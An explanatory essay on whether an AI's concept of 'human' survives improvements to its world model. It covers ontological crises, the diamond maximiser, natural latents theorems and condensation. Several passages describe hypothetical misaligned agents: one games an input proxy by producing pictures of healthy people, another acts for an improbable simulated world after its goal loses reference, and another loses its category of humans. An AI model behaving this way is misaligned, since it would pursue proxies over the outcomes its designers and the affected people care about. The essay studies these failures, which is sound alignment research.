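# Is "human" a concept that an AI would keep as its model of the world improves?

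## What is being asked, and why might an AI's concept of "human" change?

Many proposals for keeping advanced artificial intelligence safe tell an AI not to harm humans, to protect them, or to find out what they would want and act on that. An AI can follow such an instruction only if something inside it represents humans, much as a chess program can protect its king only if it stores the king's position. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have asked for well over a decade what happens to a goal like this when the AI learns more and reorganises its internal picture of the world. The category the designers attached the goal to may stay the same, shift, split into several, or disappear.

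An agent's *world model* is its internal model of its surroundings, which it uses to predict and plan. Its *ontology* is the set of things and categories that the model uses to describe the world. One model might describe a street as people, cars and shop fronts, and another as a cloud of coloured points, yet both could predict the next second of video. When learning changes the categories, for example from atoms to nuclei and electrons, the change is called an *ontology refinement*. Many important categories are *latent variables*, or latents, which are quantities that a model infers but never observes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die whose bias an observer has to infer from the rolls. "Human" is a latent in the same sense, because a camera supplies only pixels and the model has to infer that a person is there.

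*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the difficulty. De Blanc assumes that a goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, and that programmers write this rule in terms of an ontology they understand. An agent stuck with one ontology would not be very powerful, so at some point it will replace the one its programmers knew. The old rule may then be undefined over the new states, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If temperature is defined as the movement of atoms, and the agent adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms as such, it is no longer obvious how the rule should score the new states.

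One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an input signal is a proxy that the agent may find ways to manipulate. For example, an AI with a goal about pictures of healthy people could produce the pictures itself without making anyone healthier.

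A goal can survive a change of ontology, but how well it survives depends on which category it names. In a small example from de Blanc, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method searches for the pair of mappings under which each model best simulates the other, then uses the mapping to translate the old goal. The translated goal gave the new right-hand cell a score of 1 and every other cell 0. But the new middle cell had no clear counterpart, and the mapping divided it almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old interior cells. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the translated version would have given the middle cell about half a point.

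An AI's goals can mention humans as the beings to look after or as the source of its instructions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives them the second role, proposing that a very powerful AI should carry out what humankind would wish if people knew more and thought faster. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and goes by what Fred would want gives him box B.

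A plan like this requires someone to decide whose wishes count. The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose values the AI has to work out and act on. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment, defines this set as all existing humans. The entry includes infants and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will live in the resulting future and partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unfair. It excludes other mammals, the dead and any minds elsewhere in the universe, because existing humans, once extrapolated, can choose to protect or include them if that is right, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. A commenter on the entry doubted that this choice is as obvious as it looks and listed alternatives: weighting people by their present influence, counting everyone who has ever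 lived, or counting future generations.

Whichever base is chosen, the AI still has to identify its members. Arbital's argument for leaving others out assumes a correct list of existing humans. If the AI's category of "human" had drifted and missed some people, they would have no vote, and only the goodwill of the rest could correct the error.

### The diamond maximiser

The best-known illustration of the problem is in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which describes an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The example therefore avoids the vagueness of human values and isolates the question of how a goal connects to an agent's model of the world.

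Suppose the programmers know the atomic physics of about 1900 and nothing of nuclei. They give the agent unlimited computing power and a world model whose basic elements are atoms, so every possible universe is a collection of atoms. A carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The goal of making diamond is then easy to write as maximizing the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The agent considers many possible atomic universes, weights each by how well it fits the sensor readings, estimates how much diamond each action would produce, and takes the action with the highest expected count.

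Then experiments reveal the nucleus. A person who wanted diamonds would easily accept that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*, which means redefining the terms of a goal so that they pick out the intended things in a new ontology. Nothing in the agent's design does this. The nuclear model has protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects of type 6, so the goal no longer refers to anything in the world, and the count is zero whatever the agent does. Arbital lists the search for a rebinding formula as an open problem.

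The agent keeps acting even then. Its programmers allowed it to consider only atomic universes, and the simplest one that still fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore chooses actions for their effect on diamond in the supposed world outside that computer. Letting it consider universes made of quarks would not help if its goal gave all of them the same value, because its choices would still depend entirely on the small probability that carbon is fundamental. A goal about humans could fail in a similar way. An AI that had lost its old category might keep acting for the sake of whatever still met the old definition in some improbable part of its model.

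Arbital separates two difficulties. *Unknown substrate* means that designers may not know what the thing they care about is ultimately made of. They may know that a carbon nucleus has six protons and that protons are made of quarks, but not what, if anything, quarks are made of. *Unknown representation* means that designers may know what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory inputs. One of those programs might contain an atom-by-atom model of the Earth in a format nobody knows how to decode.

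Of these, unknown representation is likely to cause problems sooner. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new physics. Similarly, an AI could presumably change how it represents humans without discovering anything new about human nature. Further training might be enough.

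A commenter on Arbital's page called the diamond problem an artifact of the toy example, which tempts designers to define diamond by hand. The commenter argued that an AI that learned from experience what a "programmer" is could use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under a new physics. Its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs. This objection is strong today, because large neural networks learn categories such as carbon and people from data rather than from definitions written by developers. But the problem largely remains in another form, because whether a learned category carries over depends on what the learning process picked out and on whether the improved model still includes that thing.

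There is some reason to expect that an AI would be more likely to keep "human" than "carbon atom". *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that an AI with well-specified safety properties could stop believing that human beings exist, and then do something strange and perhaps catastrophic. But the essay considers everyday perceptual categories, including people, fairly unlikely to become alien as a system improves. Physics has replaced its basic categories several times since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has barely changed. This history makes the guess plausible, but it is a history of human minds and includes no learner much more capable than a person.

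### The natural abstractions hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a more general reason for optimism. His *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) set out a research project on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the claim that many different learners in the same world converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. The argument starts from physics. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds to little beyond the gear's angle of rotation, because noise wipes out nearly all other information about the atoms before it can travel far. On this view, the information that matters far away from most systems is a tiny fraction of what it would take to describe the whole system, and human concepts summarize that information.

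A learner's goals should then affect its concepts less than one might expect. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because their effects never reach it in any predictable way, but it gains a great deal by tracking where the cat is and which way it is moving. The same is true of almost anything else near the cat, whatever it is trying to do. The hypothesis also doesn't require every learner to hold every concept. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will form one after seeing it a few times.

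If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, alignment becomes much easier. Wentworth points out that people's values concern latents such as trees, cars and other humans, rather than the positions of particles. An AI that formed the same latents would already have the concepts needed to specify a goal. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he calls the hypothesis an empirical claim that researchers at the time lacked even the tools to test.

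The evidence most often cited for it is the way children learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe two- and three-year-olds as able to work out roughly what "dog" covers from a few examples, with no systematic evidence of what it does not cover. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much evidence a child would need if a new word could mean anything. If the child's visual input is a million bits, and every yes-or-no function of that input is a possible meaning, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings, and singling one out takes 2^1,000,000 bits of evidence. That number has about 300,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Since real children need only a handful of examples, they must already have a short list of candidate concepts when they hear the word. And since they mostly come to understand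 one another, their lists must largely match.

This is strong evidence of convergence among humans, but humans share most of their brain design and much of their upbringing, so *Natural Abstractions* treats the similarity between their minds as only weak support for a claim about all minds. Wentworth and Lorell add that today's neural networks seem to contain many human-interpretable concepts, and that different networks resemble one another internally. They also acknowledge a worry, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models with quite different internal parts can make exactly the same predictions. In their theory of natural latents, they try to specify when one model's concepts must translate into another's despite such differences.

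### Four claims

"An AI will keep our concept of a human" runs together several claims that need different evidence:

1. A learner forms a concept of "human" at all.
2. Different learners form the same one.
3. The concept survives ontology refinement.
4. Its boundary falls where people would want it.

Two AI systems could each form a concept of "human" but differ on what it covers. A driving system might group together upright figures that could step into the road, and a hospital system might group together bodies with a certain physiology. Engineers could reasonably label either group "human". The two systems would classify nearly every person the same way, but would classify a scarecrow at the roadside differently.

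Even if different learners share a concept, it may not survive as their models of the world improve. Ten diamond maximisers built to the same design would have identical concepts of carbon, and learning nuclear physics would break all ten goals in the same way. Similarly, the word-learning evidence shows that people at one stage of knowledge share their categories, but not whether those categories would survive in a much better model. A concept also doesn't need to be shared to last, since a single AI could permanently keep a concept of "human" that no other learner has.

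A concept can also survive refinement and still have its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the diamond maximiser does rebind "carbon" to mean a nucleus with six protons. That definition includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons and is radioactive. The agent could have settled on carbon-12 instead. Either definition might stay fixed for ever, and chemistry alone does not determine which one the agent's designers meant. According to Arbital, the same kind of choice arises over whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, once "person" is defined by brain regions and mental abilities that chimpanzees partly share. Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about whether the facts could ever settle such a boundary for "human".

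## When is a concept guaranteed to carry over between two world models?

Wentworth and Lorell worked out when a latent in one world model can always be recovered from another model that makes the same predictions. Their result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learned a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. They could be two people, a person and an AI, or one AI before and after an ontology refinement. Alice wants to be sure that her latent can be computed from Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

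For example, someone takes a pack of cards with one card missing, writes down the order of the 51 cards, shuffles them thoroughly, and writes down the order again. The two lists, X1 and X2, are the *observables*, the parts of the world that both agents can see. Before looking, Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible pair of lists, but they may explain the lists with different latents. Alice's latent is the identity of the missing card. Bob's might be the set of 51 remaining cards, the missing card and the name of whoever lost it, or the whole first list.

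### Mediation and redundancy

The guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent A satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent once A is known:

P[X1, X2 | A] = P[X1 | A] × P[X2 | A]

The bar means "given". At first the two lists are related, because any card in one must also be in the other. But once Alice knows which card is missing, she can learn nothing more about the second list from the first, because the shuffle removed every other connection between them.

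A latent satisfies *redundancy* if either observable is enough to work it out alone. There must be one function that computes it from X1 and another that computes it from X2:

A = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

Alice can find the missing card by checking either list, so her latent satisfies redundancy too. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. The whole first list satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more from it about X2. But it fails redundancy, because nobody can reconstruct the old order from the new one. The suit of the missing card satisfies redundancy but not mediation. If Alice knows only that a club is missing, she can still learn from the first list which club will be absent from the second. A natural latent has to contain all the information the two observables share and no other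 information.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(A | X1) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once X1 is known. It is zero if X1 determines A, and one bit if X1 leaves two equally likely values for A. A latent A is redundant to within ε if H(A | X1) and H(A | X2) are both at most ε. The mediation error, I(X1; X2 | A), is the average number of bits that X1 provides about X2 once A is known.

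Temperature is a standard example of an approximate natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two sensors each misread the weather 5 percent of the time, independently of each other. The weather mediates perfectly between the two readings, but a single reading leaves about 0.29 bits of doubt about it. No other latent would meet both conditions exactly. Because the sensors sometimes disagree, only a constant could be known with certainty from either reading alone, and a constant would explain none of the connection between them. If each observable consisted of ten independent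 readings instead of one, either set would almost always show whether it was raining, so the weather would come close to meeting both conditions.

### Why the latent carries over

The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. If X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent B, and Alice can work out her latent A from either X1 or X2 alone, then anyone who knows B can work out A.

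The exact case can be proved by fixing a value of B. Mediation then makes X1 and X2 independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But redundancy makes both equal to A, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So the value of B determines the value of A. In the card example, if Bob's latent left open whether the seven or the eight of clubs was missing, the first list would settle the question and so change what Bob expected from the second. The lists would still be dependent given his latent, so it would not satisfy mediation.

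The same reasoning gives a bound when the conditions hold only approximately:

H(A | B) ≤ I(X1; X2 | B) + H(A | X1) + H(A | X2)

This holds because Bob's remaining uncertainty about A has two parts, one that seeing X1 would remove and one that it would leave. The part it would leave is at most H(A | X1). The part it would remove is information that X1 carries about A. Since X2 nearly determines A, almost all of that is also information that X1 carries about X2, and the mediation error limits how much of this can remain once Bob knows B. The last term comes from the uncertainty that X2 leaves about A.

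Every other mediator contains at least the information in a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, the theorem applies in each direction and each latent is a function of the other. The two latents can differ only in how they label the possibilities. For example, "the seven of clubs is missing" and "the pack holds every card except the seven of clubs" are the same latent.

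If Bob's latent mediates, Alice's needs only to be redundant to be computable from his. For example, the suit of the missing card is not a natural latent, but Bob can work it out from any latent that fully explains the connection between the lists. Likewise, if Alice's latent mediates, any redundant latent of Bob's can be computed from hers. So when an AI's model improves, an old concept could still be recoverable from the new model even if it is too crude to explain everything its observables share.

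A recoverable concept may still be hard to find. The function from B to A can be arbitrarily complicated, and the theorem gives no method for discovering it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would have to work out which words refer to which latents. An engineer looking for a concept inside a trained network has much the same problem, even if the theorem guarantees that the information is there.

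The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will represent a natural latent as a distinct concept. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many will. A system with limited capacity that has to predict X2 from X1 could save space by passing along only the smallest mediator. A system that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking information that every input reveals. Both pressures favor the natural latent. This argument is plausible, but it depends on which learners training or evolution tends to produce, which the proof doesn't cover.

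### Why only natural latents carry a guarantee

Conversely, if Alice's latent satisfies mediation and can be computed from any mediator Bob might use, then it must be a natural latent.

The proof relies on Bob being free to choose any latent that makes X1 and X2 independent, including X1 itself. In the card example, he would then memorize the first list and predict the second from it, without a separate concept of a missing card. Alice's latent can be computed from that choice only if it can be computed from X1. Bob could also have chosen X2, so for the guarantee to hold, her latent must be computable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

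A concept that fails this test may still carry over. The guarantee has to cover every possible Bob, including one who stores raw data and forms no concepts. In the example of the two rain sensors, a Bob who used one sensor's reading as his latent would be wrong about the weather 5 percent of the time, so Alice has no guarantee that "rain" carries over exactly. But most learners with any reason to predict the weather would presumably have a concept of rain. If a concept isn't a natural latent, whether it carries over depends on what the other learner is like, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

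### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example in which an agent called Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once Carol knows it. The median is approximately redundant because she can read the first batch's median from that batch and nearly always guess it from the second. Wentworth and Lorell summed over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts and found that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

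A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. After 1,000 flips, Carol's estimate of the bias is accurate to about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6 percent of the possibilities, and within it the doubt is roughly one bit, so the average doubt is about 0.06 bits. The doubtful range shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so cutting the error to a tenth would take about a hundred times as many.

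The general theorem allows for the larger redundancy error on both sides, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Here we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median completely and only the second contributes an error. If Bob's model of the coin contains its bias, while Carol's contains only the cruder category "mostly heads", Bob can nearly always recover her category from his latent.

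Most of the remaining error comes from a few cases. If the bias is 0.9, Bob is practically certain of the median, but if it is exactly 0.5, he can only guess. The average error is small because such coins are rare. So a concept can translate almost perfectly on average and still leave the boundary cases undecided.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob make equal predictions about the observables:

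P[X1, X2 | Alice's model] = P[X1, X2 | Bob's model]

Alice and Bob don't have to agree about anything else, so Bob could know far more about the rest of the world. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to outlast their current theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory carries over to the new one. But learning usually changes at least some predictions, and the theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy but not for small differences between the two agents' predictions.

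The agents must also divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way. The two parts don't have to be separate in space or time, but whether a latent is natural can depend on the division. Take 1,000 rolls of a biased die. If X1 is a single roll and X2 is the other 999, X1 reveals very little about the bias, and redundancy fails badly. If each part contains 500 rolls, both give a good estimate of the bias. A concept is therefore natural only relative to particular observables, and an AI that had different sensors or grouped its data differently might have no reason to use the division that makes a human concept natural.

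Finally, each agent's latent has to explain all of the dependence between X1 and X2. If Bob kept track only of whether the missing card was red or black, the two lists would still be related in ways his latent didn't explain, and Alice couldn't recover the missing card from his latent. This is a reasonable requirement for an ideal modeler, but a real network may capture only most of a dependence. The part it misses counts as mediation error and loosens the bound.

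### Latents that stay uncertain

Unlike the median, the coin's bias never satisfies redundancy in the strict sense, because no finite number of flips determines every decimal place. For cases like this, Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser condition, which lets the latent remain uncertain as long as someone who has seen one observable would learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. They call a latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation a *stochastic* natural latent, and one that meets the strict condition a *deterministic* natural latent.

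A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, illustrates the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents (∃ means "there exists"). Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up, and your skin gets goose pimples, at about the same temperatures. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know whether it is 12 degrees or 14. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent here. The corresponding deterministic one is just whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog.

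Stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee because they can contain noise. Alice could define her latent as the missing card plus the result of a private coin toss. The looser condition would still hold, because the lists would be independent given this latent and neither would contain any information about the toss. But Bob could not recover the toss. In the forum version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier draft based on stochastic latents mediocre, largely because this problem put an awkward caveat on every result.

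Stochastic latents, however, are easier to find in data. A researcher can look for three variables where each mediates between the other two. It would therefore be useful to know that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of similar quality does too. This is easy to show in the exact case, where removing the noise leaves a deterministic latent. The approximate case is much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair.

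The problem remained open for a year. Large language models helped solve it in August 2026 by producing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant times the total error of the best stochastic one. The constant was 1,771 in the original proof, compared with 9 in the failed attempt, and follow-up proofs soon brought it down to 96. It can't be lower than about 1.95, and numerical experiments suggest that the smallest possible constant is close to 2.

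The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a sharp version with an error below 0.1 bits, which is useful. If the total error is 0.05 bits, the guaranteed limit is 4.8 bits, which is no help for a yes-or-no category, because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of information. With a constant of 2, the limit would be 0.1 bits. So the theorem shows that a sufficiently good fuzzy concept always has a sharp version, but the proved bounds are too loose for most realistic levels of noise.

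### From one concept to a hierarchy

The theorems so far each concern one latent, but a world model contains many concepts at different levels. For example, "animal", "dog" and "Rex" all help to explain the same photograph. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with how to divide a whole model into concepts and when two agents must divide it the same way.

The theory builds on data compression. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains the connection through entropy, which is close to the average length of the shortest code that can describe a set of observations. But a short code for all the observations needn't contain recognizable concepts. According to *Condensation and relevance* (Abram Demski, 2026), compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate droplets, so that you can answer a typical question by looking up only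 a few of them.

Suppose there are four photographs, two of one dog and two of another dog of the same breed. The breed takes 3 bits to describe, each dog's markings take 5 bits, and the details specific to each photograph, such as pose and lighting, take another 10 bits. All of these vary independently, and every photograph clearly shows the breed and the dog's markings. Describing one photograph takes 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 bits, and describing all four together takes 3 + (2 × 5) + (4 × 10) = 53 bits.

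In condensation, each latent has a label that lists the observations it contributes to. The breed contributes to all four photographs, one dog's markings contribute to two, and the pose contributes to one. Together, the latents that contribute to a photograph must contain everything needed to reconstruct it. The *conditioned score* measures how much a reader has to look up to answer questions about a chosen set of observations S:

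score(S) = the sum of H(Y | latents above Y), over every latent Y that contributes to anything in S

The latents "above" Y are those that contribute to every observation Y contributes to, and to others too. In the example, the breed is above each dog's markings. The score can never be lower than the entropy of S, because the latents in the sum must contain enough information to reconstruct S. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every choice of S.

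The table gives the scores, in bits, for four ways of storing the information in the photographs.

| How the information is stored | One photo | Two photos of the same dog | One photo of each dog | All four photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 18 | 28 | 33 | 53 |
| Breed, markings and photo details stored separately | 18 | 28 | 33 | 53 |
| Everything in one shared record | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
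| One record per dog, each including the breed, plus photo details | 18 | 28 | 36 | 56 |
| Each photo stored on its own | 18 | 36 | 36 | 72 |

The single shared record is as short as possible for all four photographs, so ordinary compression gives no reason to reject it. But answering a question about one photograph requires reading the whole record. Keeping one record per dog works well unless a question involves both dogs, because the reader then has to look up the breed twice. Only the version with separate levels reaches the minimum in every column.

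Two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree on each latent combined with all the latents above it. Each such bundle in either condensation is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other. The theorem compares bundles because individual latents can differ. For example, one agent might number dogs' markings differently for each breed, so that pattern 7 means a white ear on a terrier and a black tail on a spaniel. Its markings latent alone wouldn't match anyone else's, but its markings and breed latents together would.

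No natural latent exists across the four photographs when each is treated as a separate observation. The breed can be worked out from any of them, but it doesn't make them independent, because two photographs of the same dog also share its markings. Adding both dogs' markings to the latent would make the photographs independent, but the latent could no longer be worked out from any one photograph, because each shows only one dog. If the photographs are grouped by dog, the breed is a natural latent between the two pairs. Within each pair, the breed plus that dog's markings is a natural latent between the two photographs. Condensation includes both levels in one structure. It also covers natural latents as a special case, because any natural latent yields a condensation with one shared latent and a private remainder for each observation.

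*Elementary condensation*, a 2026 explainer by Jan Kirchner, summarizes the claim roughly as follows: a dataset has a correct set of concepts, and any two agents who divide the data up well enough will find it. That is accurate for data that allows a perfect condensation, but very little data does. In a perfect condensation, every observation must reveal the exact value of every latent that contributes to it, so one blurred photograph would be enough to rule it out.

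In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a weaker version called *almost perfect condensation*. It limits the number of latents, requires them to account for nearly all the dependence between observations, and requires only that a large enough sample of the relevant observations nearly determine each latent. Eisenstat's example is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. An observer can learn little about either die from a single sum, but each die contributes to many sums, so an observer with enough of them can work out the biases. If two agents both found almost perfect condensations of this data, their latents should match one to one, as long as no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of observations. Eisenstat considers the example somewhat artificial and would like to find more realistic ones.

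The match becomes looser when latents overlap more. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's position and another the shape of a branch. An observer can locate the tree without looking at a tiny branch, so the two latents separate cleanly. But if the branch makes up much of the tree, the observer needs to see some of it to know the tree's shape, and the theory no longer guarantees a one-to-one match.

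Eisenstat's clearest example is a random walk, in which a value moves up or down by one step at random at each moment. An agent could summarize the walk by recording its value halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Once the value at one of these points is known, everything before it is independent of everything after it, so the recorded values are latents that explain the dependence exactly. An agent who recorded values a third of the way along each interval instead would do just as well. A few of one agent's latents together would approximately determine each of the other's, but the latents wouldn't correspond one to one. Eisenstat leaves open whether any theorem could establish a closer match.

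## Does "human" meet those conditions?

The word "human" could name either of two latents, and each has to explain a different set of observables. The first, the *general properties* of humans, is the collection of facts that hold for people in general, such as how many chromosomes they have and when they learn to talk. The second, the *label* "human", is the fact that a particular being is human.

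### General properties and labels

The general properties link one person to another. *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a set of research notes on natural latents, uses mai tai cocktails as an example. Mai tais presumably share a natural latent made up mostly of chemical facts. Nobody knows all these facts, but close study of one or a few glasses would reveal them quite well. A learner could therefore discover the category by looking for objects that share such a latent.

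A learner who studied only one person could get some of the general properties of humans wrong, because that person might have six fingers on one hand or might never have learned to talk. Two random groups of 10,000 people, however, would show nearly the same general properties. Once the learner knew those properties, the details of one group would reveal almost nothing more about the other, as long as few people had close relatives in the other group. The general properties are therefore close to being a natural latent between large groups, much as a coin's bias is between large batches of flips.

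The label "human" links the parts of one being, since an observer can tell from a face, a voice, a hand or a drop of blood that its owner is human. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports a small test of labels like this, using a classic dataset of about 150 irises with four measurements each. A standard clustering program sorted the flowers twice from different starting points, with each run representing a separate learner. Leaving out any one measurement lost at most 0.18 bits of information about a flower's label. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing them left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other run's labels. The theory's upper limits for this uncertainty were 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other, but those limits ignore slight differences between the two runs' predictions about new flowers.

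The iris program treated the measurements as independent within each cluster, which made mediation hold automatically. That assumption is false for people. Even if you know that a body is human, you can still learn a lot about its left hand from its right, such as its size and age. Nearly every cell also contains the person's whole genome, so the natural latent across someone's cells is closer to "this particular genome" than to "human". *Interoperable High Level Structures* gives the similar example of a tree, whose genome a botanist could sequence from any of many small parts.

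This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the label "human" still satisfies redundancy, and anyone who has a latent that mediates can work out a redundant one from it. An AI that fully explained how the parts of a body resemble one another would therefore have enough information to tell that the body was human, even if it stored no separate label. The parts have to be large enough for this to work. Redundancy fails if each observable is a single atom, since a carbon atom from a person is no different from one in a tree.

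The two latents also depend on each other, because a learner needs to know which beings are human to find their general properties, and needs some idea of those properties to decide which beings are human. Clustering programs usually handle this by guessing the labels, calculating the average properties of each cluster, reassigning the labels and repeating until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different clusters, which is one reason two learners with the same data may not draw exactly the same boundary.

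*Interoperable High Level Structures* suggests that latents shared across objects fit nouns and latents shared across the features of one object fit adjectives, though it says the two accounts are not equivalent. It predicts that nouns will differ less between minds than adjectives will. The features people use often depend on human senses, so "red" may mean little to a mind without eyes, but a mind would have to miss a lot of information to overlook a whole cluster of objects. If so, an AI with sensors unlike our senses should still discover that people are a kind of thing, but it may use different cues from ours to decide whether a particular being is one of them.

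### Why there is a gap around humans

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* treats each thing as a point in a space with a dimension for every property, such as shape, color or DNA. In this space, the people alive today form a dense cluster with a wide gap around it. A being with human DNA almost always has a human skeleton and human parents and, after a few years, usually speaks a human language. A learner that knows some of these facts can predict the rest, almost regardless of which ones it knows.

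The gap is easy to see in genetic data. According to Scientific American, two people generally differ by about 0.1 percent genetically, and a person and a chimpanzee differ by about fifteen times as much. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) found more differences between apes than earlier estimates had. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome did not line up one to one with another ape genome, partly because repetitive stretches of DNA are hard to align. The study dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago.

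The gap exists because everything in between died out. In *Gaps in the Mind* (1993), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks you to imagine standing on the coast of Somalia and holding your mother's hand, while she holds her mother's hand, and so on westward across Africa. At one yard per person, the line would reach the ancestor you share with chimpanzees in under 300 miles. A second line, starting with that ancestor's other daughter, would run back to the coast and end with a living chimpanzee. Neither line would have a sharp break, because each daughter would resemble her mother about as closely as daughters always do. Dawkins later wrote in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) that if every ancestor had left a fossil, biologists could not divide them into separately named species.

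If all these ancestors were alive today, the yes-or-no label "human" would no longer explain how traits go together, because among beings near the middle of the chain, a more human skull would still predict a more human hand. A being's position along the chain would be a better latent, and an observer could estimate it from either the skull or the hand. "Human" would then be like the category "mostly heads" for a coin of unknown bias. It would be clear for most beings but uncertain near the dividing line, and it is sharp today only because no one near that line is still alive.

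### Why "human" rather than "mammal", "person" or "agent"?

Even with a clear gap around humans, a learner could also use broader categories that include them, such as "mammal". Condensation allows nested categories, as with the breed and the individual dogs in the photographs, so a learner can use both "human" and "mammal". *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* gives a similar example, in which points on a plane form four clusters and the clusters form two groups.

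But some methods for finding categories would miss "human". In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer and a bartender have to agree on which drinks are of the same kind. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealized learners that look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. They try to sort the drinks so that those of one kind share a natural latent and those of different kinds have nothing in common. At most one sorting can do this, so if it exists, they will both find it. Applied to animals, the same rule would group humans with chimpanzees, because they have so much in common, and then add dogs and probably every other living thing. To separate humans, both learners would first have to set aside what they already know about mammals and apes. The method allows this, but only if they share that knowledge.

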